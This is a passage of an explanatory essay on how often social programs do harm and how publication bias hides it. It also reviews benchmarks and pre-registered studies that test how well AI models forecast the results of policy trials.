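*Experimental education research*, by Sims, Anders and colleagues, extended the English data to 2025 and found that precision had not improved appreciably. The typical 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with a trial's data, is 2.4 times the size of the typical effect. Randomized trials in top economics journals do somewhat better, with an average power of about 38% according to *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024). That paper argues that larger samples would raise the figure only slightly, and that funders should pay for more trials instead of fewer, bigger ones.

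### How much harm the counts miss

A hypothetical example shows how much harm such trials can miss. Suppose the true effects of 1,000 programs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 SD and a spread, or standard deviation, of 0.10 SD. Zero is then half a spread below the average, so about 31% of the programs, or 309, do harm.

Each program now goes through one trial with a standard error of 0.08 SD, the typical gap between the estimate and the true effect due to chance. The education trials were about this precise. An estimate shows significant harm if it is below −0.157 SD, which is 1.96 standard errors below zero. The estimates vary more than the true effects because they include chance error, so their spread is √(0.10² + 0.08²), or 0.128 SD. The threshold is 0.207 SD below the average, or 1.61 times that spread. On a bell curve, 5.3% of estimates fall that low.

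Although 309 programs do harm, only 53 trials report significant harm. In about 50 of the 53, the program does harm, so an official should take such a finding seriously. But the trials detect only about one harmful program in six. Nearly all the others are among the 745 null results, and make up about a third of them. If every trial were four times as large, the standard error would halve and about 12% of trials would report significant harm, even though the programs were the same.

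Much of the hidden harm is small. Only about 7% of the programs have a true effect worse than −0.1 SD, and an official may not care whether a cheap program lowers test scores by 0.02 SD. But even when the true effect is −0.1 SD, a trial of this size would find statistically significant harm only about one time in four.

The example depends on how much the true effects differ, as these calculations show for trials with a standard error of 0.08 SD:

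| True effects of the programs | Programs that do harm | Trials reporting significant harm | Trials reporting significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly zero | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All exactly 0.05 SD | 0% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Average 0.05 SD, spread 0.07 SD | 24% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Average 0.05 SD, spread 0.10 SD | 31% | 5.3% | 20% |

Almost the same share of trials reports significant harm in the first and third rows, although no program does harm in one and nearly a quarter do in the other. The rate of significant harm alone therefore cannot show how many programs do harm. The rate of significant benefit helps, because a field in which nothing works would rarely produce it. In the education trials, 3% of results were significantly harmful and 23% significantly beneficial, which is much closer to the last two rows than to the first two. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also found that the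 effects varied more than chance would explain.

That makes it likely that some education programs do harm, but not that a quarter or a third of them do, because that share assumes that effects follow a bell curve. If most programs have effects close to zero and a few are great successes, the average can be positive with far fewer programs doing harm. The education results suggest this pattern, since the estimates ranged from −0.16 SD to 0.74 SD. In its summary of the evidence, 80,000 Hours guesses, without giving a calculation, that 1–10% of individual projects have negative effects.

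A field can also do good overall while many of its programs do harm. In the example, a program chosen at random adds 0.05 SD on average. 80,000 Hours similarly says that education as a whole probably has a positive average effect, even though most individual projects fail. Averages can also hide harm within a single program. Straight Talk on Evidence looked at 13 large trials of entire US federal programs, such as Head Start and Job Corps, and found that 11 showed either no significant benefit or a benefit that soon faded. Most of these programs give money to local bodies that spend it very differently, so good sites may have offset others that were useless or harmful.

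### What journals leave out

Journal readers see a more favorable selection of results than the counts above because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers to write up, and journals to print, significant results more often than others. Of the 22 harmful results in crime prevention, 15 came from dissertations and government reports that the reviewers found only by searching outside journals.

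The clearest measurement comes from nudges, small changes such as a simpler letter or a reminder that are meant to change behavior without rules or payments. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial run since 2015 by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. They excluded unsuitable designs and compared the remaining 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, with 26 trials published in academic journals. On average, nudges raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

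Part of the gap reflects real differences, since the academics used more face-to-face contact and worked on different problems. But DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials with no significant result were one-tenth as likely to be published, and that this accounts for 60–70% of the gap. Small samples made the problem worse, because small trials that reach significance overstate the effect, as in the tutoring example. The median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the published trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials.

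Selection distorts the results of large trials much less. In the supplement to *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos looked separately at the 16 nudge-unit trials that researchers had written up as papers. These also showed signs of selection, but their average effect was 0.97 points, close to the average for all the units' trials.

A separate analysis suggests a similar degree of selection. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, studied the most significant result from each of 328 published nudge experiments. They estimate that null and significantly harmful results appear at 8.3% of the rate of significantly beneficial ones. The average published effect was 0.53 SD. After correcting for selection and for researchers adjusting their analyses to reach significance, they estimate a true average of 0.17 SD, which they could not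 distinguish from zero.

The 8.3% figure is weaker evidence about harm than it appears. The published experiments contained almost no significantly harmful results, so Cai and colleagues could not estimate how often journals publish them. They assumed the rate was the same as for null results. The true rate could be lower because people may be reluctant to report harmful results, or higher because such results are surprising.

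Selective publication can even put the direction of an effect in doubt. Cai and colleagues examined research on whether foreign aid raises economic growth. The average effect in the published studies was positive, but after they corrected for selective publication, it was negative and not statistically significant. An earlier correction by other researchers had left a very small positive relationship. Neither result shows that aid slows growth, but a reader who averaged the published estimates would have been confident of a benefit that the corrected evidence does not establish.

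### What a model learns from published results

For most programs, the published text that a language model learns from describes successes. Suppose that, in the invented example, journals print all the trials with a significant benefit and 8.3% of the others, the rate that Cai and colleagues estimated for nudges. Of the 1,000 trials, 268 appear in print: 202 successes, 62 null results and 4 reports of harm. The average published effect is 0.17 SD, more than three times the true average. A model that learned only from these papers and reproduced their proportions would predict a significant benefit for three programs in four and significant harm for fewer than one in 50, even though 309 of the 1,000 programs do harm.

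Training a model on more papers of the same kind, or having it search the journals before it answers, would not correct this error. Either would increase its confidence in the inflated average. Asking for its sources would not help either, because each source could be real and accurately summarized.

People who know a field mainly through its journals may also overestimate how well its programs work. DellaVigna and Linos asked academic researchers and nudge practitioners to guess the average effect of the nudge units' trials. The median academic guessed 4.0 percentage points and the median practitioner 1.95. The actual average was 1.4. The practitioners may have done better because they see the trials that fail, or because they know the conditions in which government trials take place.

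Some unpublished results are still available to a model, because many government reports and dissertations are online and one of the two nudge units posts a report on every trial. A model may also have been trained on the reviews described here, which give much better base rates than the original papers. Even so, it can recite the iron law when asked about evaluation, yet forecast a typical published effect when asked about a tutoring scheme. An advisor should therefore start from sources that report every result, such as the education trials, and only then adjust for the details of the program. Without such a source, it should shrink the published average toward zero and widen its range of predicted effects on the side of harm.

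Even a complete set of trials may be a poor guide to untested programs, which are the ones officials ask about most. 80,000 Hours suspects that untested programs are worse, because researchers prefer to study promising ideas. Under Rossi's half-serious "zinc law", only programs likely to fail get evaluated, which would make untested programs better on average. His example was Social Security, which nobody had rigorously evaluated because everyone could see that it raised retired people's incomes. Both kinds of selection probably occur. An advisor can reasonably start from the 3% rate of significant harm and the 0.06 SD average for a new reading program in ordinary schools, but has much less reason to apply those figures to a cash benefit or a prison regime.

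## Tests of AI on findings already in print

The easiest way to test an AI policy advisor is to take a published study, describe the policy without its result, and ask whether the policy raised an outcome, lowered it or left it unchanged. There are thousands of such studies, and a computer can grade the answers. But a model can be right without predicting anything, either because it read the result during training or because it gave the answer that is most common in journals. Neither is much help to an official who asks about a program that nobody has tested.

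### Recall or prediction

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a study came out before that date, the data may include the paper, news stories about it and reviews that cite it. Contamination means that a test's answers are in the training data.

Telling a model to forget what it has read does not solve the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. For dates before its training cutoff, the model often reproduced the figures almost exactly, even when the researchers masked identifying details or told it not to use information from after a given date. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites similar work in which telling a model to observe an earlier cutoff only partly suppressed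 its recall of later facts. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) points out that such recall makes it hard to tell whether a model is forecasting at all.

A headline economic statistic appears in far more documents than the result of a single study, so models may memorize studies less well. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EconCausal* by giving 19 models without web access the setting, policy and outcome from each of 68 published papers and asking them to identify the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right title, journal and at least one author for 78% of the papers. GPT-5.2 did so for 7%, and the seven models with downloadable weights averaged less than 1%.

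Models were not reliably better at predicting the results of papers they could name. This is only weak evidence that they weren't recalling results, because with 68 papers only a correlation above about 0.24 would be statistically significant, and a model can learn a finding without being able to name the paper. A comparison by date is more reassuring. On papers issued after August 2025, the 12 closed models averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 78% on the main set, while the other models' average rose by one point. However, the two sets covered different topics, and in this version of the test the models also saw a related earlier finding. A cleaner test uses only results released after the cutoff, as Vivalt does.

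### Forty well-known policies

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, by Yanjie He, tests models on 40 policies from 11 countries. Yanjie He chose studies prominent enough that the models' training data probably covered them, without trying to avoid this contamination. The test therefore measures whether a model can use what it learned in training, especially when the finding is surprising.

The author labeled 13 findings obvious, 6 ambiguous and 21 counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, more parents came late after Israeli daycare centers began fining them for late pickup, apparently because the fine turned a moral obligation into a service they could buy. Scared Straight is also on the list. For 26 policies, the question was whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. The other 14 questions needed only a yes or no.

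Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, which makes 8,000 trials. One prompt was the bare question. Another told the model that it was an experienced econometrician, an economist who specializes in statistical methods. A third told it to think step by step, and a fourth made it list causes and confounding factors under set headings. The last mentioned a fictitious view among analysts that the policy had made no difference. Overall, 79.6% of the answers were correct, but the prompt made a large difference:

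| Prompt | All 40 policies | 26 questions on direction | 8 counter-intuitive questions on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 80.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Experienced econometrician" | 68.6% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Set headings | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| False analyst view | 57.1% | 34.2% | 41.6% |

The study's main claim is that reasoning helps less when a finding contradicts intuition. On questions about direction, thinking step by step added 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings and 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. The author argues that this happens because the first step of the reasoning already contains the intuitive answer, and later steps only partly correct it.

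Accuracy on direction fell by more than half when the prompt included a false analyst view that the policy had no effect. This should worry an official who often writes "most experts think this does nothing" before asking a question, because the model may simply repeat that opinion. But none of the 26 policies had a null result, so agreeing with the analysts was always wrong, and the test cannot show whether a model can tell a false consensus from a true one.

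The same gap in the questions may make the econometrician prompt look worse than it is. About 65% of the errors under that prompt were answers of "no significant change". That answer would often have been correct in the crime prevention reviews, where six in ten results were null.

### How well the main claim holds up

On questions about direction, averaged over all prompts, the models were right 69% of the time for counter-intuitive findings and 68% for obvious ones, so surprising findings do not appear to be a special weakness. GPT-5.2 reached 94.5% on the counter-intuitive questions, while the older GPT-4.1 managed only 43.2%. The weaker models' poor results therefore do not reflect a fixed limit of language models.

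Two of the eight counter-intuitive policies also greatly lower the average accuracy for that group. The models were right 39% of the time about the daycare fines and 38% of the time about laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which are listed in the benchmark as having increased violent crime. Average accuracy on the other six is about 79%, well above the figure for obvious findings. Researchers still dispute the effect of the handgun laws, as the author acknowledges, so some of the answers marked wrong on that policy may be reasonable readings of conflicting evidence.

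The remaining finding is that step-by-step reasoning helped less on counter-intuitive cases. The difference is highly significant in the author's regression, but the regression includes yes-or-no questions, which make up 13 of the 21 counter-intuitive cases. The models got 98.7% of yes-or-no questions right, so reasoning could hardly improve on that. Comparing the gains of 26.7 and 13.8 points avoids this problem, but those figures come from only 13 and eight policies. The 8,000 trials do not make up for having so few policies, because models tended to repeat the same answer. Taking the majority answer from each set of ten trials raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%.

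The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. If smaller classes raised test scores, the correct answer is "decrease", because the question is about what would have happened without them. A model answering without step-by-step reasoning might overlook the "not" and answer "increase". Thinking step by step added 26.7 points to the models' accuracy on the direction of obvious findings, so with the bare question they got at most 73% right. Misleading intuition cannot easily explain those errors, because intuition gives the right answer on obvious findings. Overlooking the "not" could explain them, and careful reasoning would correct it. Asking the same questions without the "not" would show how much the wording matters.

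The label "counter-intuitive" is uncertain because educated people can disagree about which result to expect. The author assigned the label, then asked three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine to guess the results. Their agreement scored 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

He also finds no link between accuracy and how often other researchers had cited a study, and infers that the models were not simply looking up famous results. But all 40 studies were prominent, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a link. The benchmark gives good evidence that the prompt can change an answer, but much weaker evidence that surprising findings are a special problem.

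### Larger collections of studies

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on many more studies, using 276 field experiments (experiments in real-world settings) from leading economics journals. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, extracted each experiment's design and conclusions, then wrote two alternatives to each conclusion, one reversing it and one stating that there was no relationship. For a finding that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. The GPT models had to pick the true conclusion from the three.

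The best model tested, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, was right 78% of the time across 1,261 conclusions. When Chen and colleagues repeated each question 20 times, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Because the model can give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, an official cannot check an answer by asking again.

The evidence is thin for the paper's claim that the models struggle with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. No topic by itself was significantly related to accuracy, though some combinations of topic and tone were. For example, GPT-4o with the basic prompt did better on ethnicity when the conclusion was positive. But topic and tone together explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy. For GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning they explained 1.7%, which could easily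 be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's memory of the papers is not a major concern, because its training data ended in October 2023 and it did best on papers published in journals in 2024. But economists often circulate papers for years before a journal publishes them, so its training data may have included earlier versions. The researchers also found errors in AI summaries. They discarded 377 of the conclusions that Claude had extracted, nearly a quarter, because these made no sense or did not appear in the papers.

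A model with extra training in one field might do better. Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on experiments that tried to reduce food waste or change what people eat. They had 208 effects from 74 papers and kept 41 for testing. The model correctly predicted the direction of 79% of those 41.

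That figure is probably too high, because the team tried four prompt wordings on the test effects and chose the most accurate one. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 79% across the four. The team also split the data by effect, so some test effects may have come from papers the model had trained on.

Kaiser and colleagues then tested the model on 12 effects from experiments that were still unpublished. It got an average of 6.6 right, or 55%, while always guessing the most common direction would have got six right. This is not conclusive, because a model with a true accuracy of 79% would get seven or fewer of the 12 right about one time in 12. Still, the result gives little reason to expect 79% accuracy on new programs.

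### A model that always answers "it helps"

Even with no contamination, a model that always predicts a benefit can outscore a more discerning one. Suppose a test uses 100 published findings: 80 benefits, 12 null results and 8 harms. The model that always predicts a benefit gets 80 right, although it misses every harm. A model that tries to tell the programs apart scores lower if it makes more than 20 mistakes of any kind.

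| Published finding | Number | Right answers from "it helps" every time | Right answers from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| No effect | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Harm | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| All findings | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The model that always predicts "it helps" scores four points higher on overall accuracy, although only the second model correctly identifies any harmful programs. One remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each of the three kinds of finding and average the results, which gives the first model 33% and the second 68%.

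The ranking also depends on which findings are in the test. On the mix of results in the crime prevention reviews, always answering "it helps" would be right only 36% of the time, while the second model would be right 62% of the time if it kept the same success rate on each kind of result. Accuracy on published benefits is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on all the programs that governments try.

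Fixed answers also score surprisingly well on real benchmarks. On He's 40 policies, answering "no" to every yes-or-no question and "decrease" to all the others would score 70%, higher than the three human raters (63% to 65%) and GPT-4.1 (67.6%). Nobody would know to choose those answers without seeing the answer key, but their score shows how lopsided the key is.

The full EconCausal benchmark has more than 1,800 questions, including some with null or mixed results. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 1B, got 57% of the economics questions right, and its scores are almost exactly what it would get by answering "increase" every time. The best models reached 84%, so they do more than repeat one answer. But Lee and colleagues report that, on the economics questions, the 19 models averaged 80% on increases, 66% on decreases and only 18% on null results. On finance questions with null results,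 the models averaged 10%.

That is a serious weakness in a policy advisor because null results are common among social programs. A benchmark that grades only the direction of change also cannot show how well a model recognizes harmful programs, since an increase may be good, as with employment, or bad, as with crime.

Some models also do better when the evidence favors government action. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,056 EconCausal findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Seventeen models were more accurate when the finding matched what supporters of intervention would expect. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for those with downloadable weights. In welfare and redistribution, the area closest to social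 programs, the gap was 14.7 points.

The models' higher accuracy on findings that matched the pro-intervention view need not come from ideology. Among the findings that matched one side or the other, 58% matched the pro-intervention view, as did about 60% of the models' corresponding answers. A model that leans toward the more common answer will be more accurate when that answer is right. The gap remained after the researchers matched questions by topic and difficulty, but three of the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on findings that matched the free-market view. Evaluators should therefore measure each model's lean separately.

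### Choosing how to study a policy

An AI that cannot predict a policy's effect might still help officials plan a study to measure it. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 744 published studies of real policies. The model receives a description of a policy and its background, then proposes a study design, including the outcome, the groups to compare and the statistical method. The score measures how closely the proposal matches the published design, so it does not show whether the model can predict the policy's effect. A good design may lose points if it differs from the published one.

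To limit contamination, the main results use only the 74 studies published in 2025. Among the models working alone, GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1. It did fairly well at naming the outcome to measure, but chose the published method only 49.3% of the time. Shi and colleagues then built a system in which several AI agents divide the work and check each other. This raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665 and its score for choosing the method to 51.5%.

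In 42 of the 74 studies, or 57%, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. Always choosing this method would have matched the researchers' choice more often than any model working alone did, though the multi-agent system reached 65% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

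## Forecasts made before trial results were known

Forecasters who commit themselves before a trial's results are known can't be recalling the answer, and the trial may turn out to show harm or no effect. Researchers have collected such forecasts from people for years, but only recently from AI. The human forecasts are the standard an AI policy advisor has to beat.

### How well people predict trials

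The largest collection of these forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

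In a thread about the paper, Vivalt advises policymakers who collect forecasts to shrink the predicted effects by about half. If forecasters expect a training scheme to raise earnings by 0.2 standard deviations, an official following this advice would plan for 0.1. This adjustment can correct a forecast that is too large, but not one that predicts a benefit from a program that does harm.

Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's own field made no difference. Confident forecasters were less accurate than doubtful ones, which Vivalt explains by saying that the best forecasters tend to be less certain. But each person was slightly more accurate when they felt more confident than usual. An official should therefore not prefer one advisor over another for sounding surer, but can give slightly more weight to the forecasts each advisor is surest about.

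Averaging forecasts from even a small crowd also improves accuracy, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to predict how hard people would work at pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes under 15 different incentives. The average expert forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts came closer to the results than nonexperts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives from best to worst. The experiment had about 550 people per incentive, so chance had little influence on the results. Pressing keys is also much simpler than anything people have to do in a social program.

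Vivalt, in *Forecasting research results*, describes earlier work with Aidan Coville of the World Bank in which policymakers expected more of programs than researchers did, and were confident that the effects would be above zero. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were too optimistic and hardly reacted to information about a pilot. Those who considered themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to evidence that the program didn't work.

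*Social interventions gone wrong*, an old quiz from 80,000 Hours, illustrates how hard it is to predict trial results. It has eight questions about whether seven programs helped, made no difference or did harm. Two of the answers are "positive", two are "negative" and four are "no effect". One of the programs with no effect was a set of 16 educational software products. The US Department of Education chose them after expert panels had reviewed 40 candidates, and 12 of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards, but they made no noticeable difference to test scores. One of the successes is Big Brothers Big Sisters, which pairs a child with an adult volunteer, much as the Cambridge-Somerville study did. In its trial, the children with mentors were 46% less likely to start using illegal drugs.

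The quiz can't measure skill very well. A player who picks answers at random has a 9% chance of getting at least five right, and one who answers "no effect" every time will get four. The quiz also seems designed to surprise, so a low score does not show that a player would do badly on ordinary programs. The answers are probably in the training data of current AI models.

### A cash payment that experts expected to help

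Forecasters got the direction of the effect wrong, for example, in *How Effective Is (More) Money?* (Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Between July 2020 and May 2021, the researchers and a US charity randomly assigned 5,243 Americans, most of them living in poverty, to receive $2,000, $500 or nothing. $2,000 was about two months of household income for the median participant. Participants answered surveys one, six and 15 weeks later about their finances, psychological well-being, thinking and memory, and health.

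The researchers also asked 477 social scientists and policymakers and 971 members of the public to predict the results, and offered rewards for accuracy. They had collected only 1% of the follow-up surveys when they began asking. Both groups expected both payments to help on all four measures at all three dates, and expected $2,000 to help more than $500. Their average predictions ranged from 0.16 to 0.65 SD, while the actual estimates, pooled over the three dates, ranged from −0.05 to −0.14 SD. Recipients of each amount reported significantly worse finances, psychological well-being and health than people who received no money, although one of these six differences is no longer significant after a strict correction for testing several outcomes.

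Experts predicted that the $2,000 payment would improve the financial measure by 0.49 SD after one week. Halving that prediction gives about 0.25 SD, which is still far too high.

Missing survey answers may have exaggerated the harm. About 80% of the control group answered at least one follow-up survey, compared with 90% of the $500 group and 88% of the $2,000 group. If the people missing from the control group were doing especially badly, the payments would look worse than they were. Jaroszewicz and colleagues therefore describe the effects as "non-positive" instead of claiming that cash did harm. Even under extreme assumptions about the missing answers, nine of the experts' 12 average predictions for the $2,000 payment were too high, exceeding its highest plausible effects.

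The losses were mostly in how people felt about their lives. On more objective questions, such as dollar amounts or how many days something had happened, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Bank records, which 43% of participants shared, show that recipients quickly spent much of the money, apparently on necessities. The explanation that best fits the data is that the payment made people think harder about what they owed but wasn't enough to cover it. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the trial wasn't designed to test it.

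When the experts made their forecasts, there was little research on one-off payments in rich countries. Trials in poorer countries had often found benefits, so the experts may have applied a base rate from a very different setting. An AI that had read the same studies could easily have made the same mistake.

Larger payments over a longer period had mixed results. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced recipients' other income by about $1,800 a year and their labor market participation by 4.1 percentage points. In another thread, Vivalt says that recipients' well-being improved in the first year but not after that, and that many experts had expected the money to make a bigger difference. Whether working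 less is a harm is partly a value judgment, so anyone who tests forecasts of harm has to decide beforehand which direction counts as bad for each outcome.

### How Vivalt tested the models

In the study of AI forecasts introduced earlier, Vivalt gave models pre-registrations, the plans that researchers had filed in advance. Registries and web searches turned up 100 candidate studies. Of these, 39 had a plan detailed enough to forecast from and results that first became public in 2026. All but two of the 39 used some form of random assignment.

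Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into questions about specific numbers, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Neither AI model had access to the finished papers. Each question specified details such as the treatment, outcome, people and unit. Vivalt could match only 5,307 of the 14,103 questions to results in the papers. Many of those results either answered a different question or could not be converted to SD units. The main analysis uses the remaining 1,459 questions, from 36 papers.

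Six models then made forecasts from the plans. Vivalt asked them to predict the effect directly, while Ashokkumar and colleagues have models answer as participants would. Each model gave an average forecast and several points of its distribution, including the values it estimated the result had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding.

Each model forecast only papers released after its own cutoff. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore forecast all 36 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 could forecast only those released from February 2026 onward. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, had 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onward. The models did not report recalling any results from the 39 papers. They did recall some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded because findings had come out early, so they could recognize at least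 some leaked results.

### How large the errors were

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, and its average error was 0.098 SD. The better of Vivalt's two simple rules, predicting the average of the other papers, would have had a median error of 0.082 SD and an average error of 0.122 SD. Astra clearly had some skill, but its median error was almost as large as the average effect in the education trials described earlier (0.06 SD). An error of that size could make a useful education program look worthless, or a worthless one look useful.

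The median gives little information about the worst forecasts. Vivalt's main measure, the mean squared error, squares each error before averaging, so one error of 0.4 SD counts as much as 16 errors of 0.1 SD. The table shows the results for papers released from May onward. The last column covers the 19 papers with enough information to subtract the part of the error due to chance in the trials.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, 21 papers | After removing chance in the trials, 19 papers |
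|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Every model was more accurate than both simple rules. After removing the error due to chance in the trials, Astra's squared error was less than half that of the better rule. GPT-5.1 is clearly separated from the other five models, which are close together, and with 21 papers the order of those five could easily change.

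Vivalt also compares the models with a method that a careful analyst might use, which is to average the results of all other studies of the same kind of program and outcome. In an older collection of trials, this method had a median error of 0.093 SD. But the effects in those trials were larger, which makes errors larger too. When Vivalt rescaled the effects to match the trials that Astra forecast, averaging had a mean squared error of 0.035, against 0.021 for Astra, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

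The models seem to exaggerate less than people do. The best-fit line between Astra's forecasts and the results has a slope of 0.86, which suggests shrinking its forecasts by about 14%, compared with about half for human forecasts. This comparison is indirect because the people and the models forecast different studies. Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for the 36 papers, so the study can't show whether AI predicts trials better than experts do.

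On He's 40 policies, accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Vivalt tried asking for comparable studies and, in a separate prompt, for several scenarios, but neither consistently improved the forecasts. Astra's first and second answers to the same request differed by an average of only 0.011 SD, so averaging several answers from the same model can't help nearly as much as averaging several people's forecasts.

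### Whether the models know how uncertain they are

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. For numerical forecasts, Vivalt checked whether 80% of the results fell within each model's predictive intervals, the ranges between its low and high values.

For five of the six models, the intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, which is statistically consistent with 80%. With so few papers, however, a model whose true figure was somewhat below 80% could also have had a result consistent with 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3% of the results, so they were too narrow.

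To test whether a model can tell easy forecasts from hard ones, Vivalt sorted the forecasts by the width of their intervals and found that wider intervals generally went with larger errors. Coverage alone can't show this, because a model could reach 80% by giving very wide intervals for four questions out of five and very narrow ones for the fifth. Officials can use the width of the intervals as a sign of which programs most need a trial.

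The 80% figure also does not show which results the intervals missed. A model that forecasts 100 programs, 10 of them harmful, would still have 80% coverage if its intervals missed all 10 harmful programs and 10 others. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to report separately how often results fell below and above the interval. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 10% of results should fall on each side.

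### From an interval to a chance of harm

Most officials would find a probability of harm more useful than an interval, and it can be calculated from the interval. Suppose a model forecasts that a program will raise test scores by 0.04 SD, with an 80% interval from −0.06 to 0.14. If the forecast follows a bell curve, each end of the interval is 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. That distance is 0.10 here, so the forecast's standard deviation is 0.10 divided by 1.28, or 0.078. Zero is 0.04 below the middle, or 0.51 standard deviations. About 30% of a bell curve is farther below the middle than that, so the forecast implies about a 30% chance that the trial will produce a negative estimate.

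That figure is the chance that the trial reports a negative estimate, which differs from the chance that the program does harm. Vivalt asked the models to predict the trial's estimate, so their intervals include random error in the trial as well as uncertainty about the program's true effect. If the trial's standard error is 0.05 SD, the spread due to uncertainty about the true effect is √(0.078² − 0.05²), or 0.060 SD. Zero is then 0.67 standard deviations below the middle of the forecast, and the chance that the true effect is negative is about 25%.

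The same interval can have very different meanings depending on the precision of the trial:

| Standard error of the trial | Estimate below zero | True effect below zero | True effect worse than −0.05 SD | Trial reports significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | 30% | 30% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.05 SD | 30% | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.07 SD | 30% | 12% | 0.5% | 1% |

An official who sees only the forecast and its interval can't tell which row applies. The advisor should therefore give the probability that the true effect is negative and the probability that it is bad enough to matter. Evaluators can't check either probability against a single trial, because a trial gives only an estimate of the true effect, so they also need the advisor's forecast of that estimate.

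These probabilities depend on the interval being accurate. If a model's 80% intervals contain only 65% of results, as GPT-5.1's did, the real spread is wider than stated, and the 30% chance of a negative estimate becomes about 35%. The calculation also assumes a bell curve. If a program has a small chance of going badly wrong, as a mentoring scheme might if the mentors introduce children to drugs, a bell curve can greatly understate the risk of serious harm.

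In Vivalt's example of using the intervals, an official picks the most promising tenth of the treatments by their high values instead of their average forecasts, which changes between 21% and 40% of the picks. An official worried about harm could instead reject treatments whose low values are too far below zero, but Vivalt does not test this.

### Whether the models can foresee harm

Few of the results and forecasts in Vivalt's sample were negative, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives the models' accuracy on harmful effects. Vivalt's replication package contains the questions, results and forecasts, so other researchers could calculate that accuracy.

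Until they do, a hypothetical example can show what to expect of a forecaster about as good as Astra. Take the 1,000 programs from the earlier example, whose true effects average 0.05 SD with a spread of 0.10 SD, so that 309 of them do harm. Suppose a model's squared error is half that of always predicting the average, which is roughly the improvement Astra achieved. If the true effects and the predictions both follow bell curves, the model will predict a negative effect for 240 programs. Of these, 167 will do harm and 73 will not. The model will miss about 140 other harmful programs.

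That would be a real help to an official, but it would be far from a guarantee of safety. It may also be too optimistic. Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145 even after removing the error due to chance in the trials, while always predicting the average in this example would score 0.01. A model with errors as large as Astra's on these programs would do worse than one that always predicted the average. Vivalt notes that a few papers with large errors account for much of the total, so the errors on ordinary programs may well be smaller.

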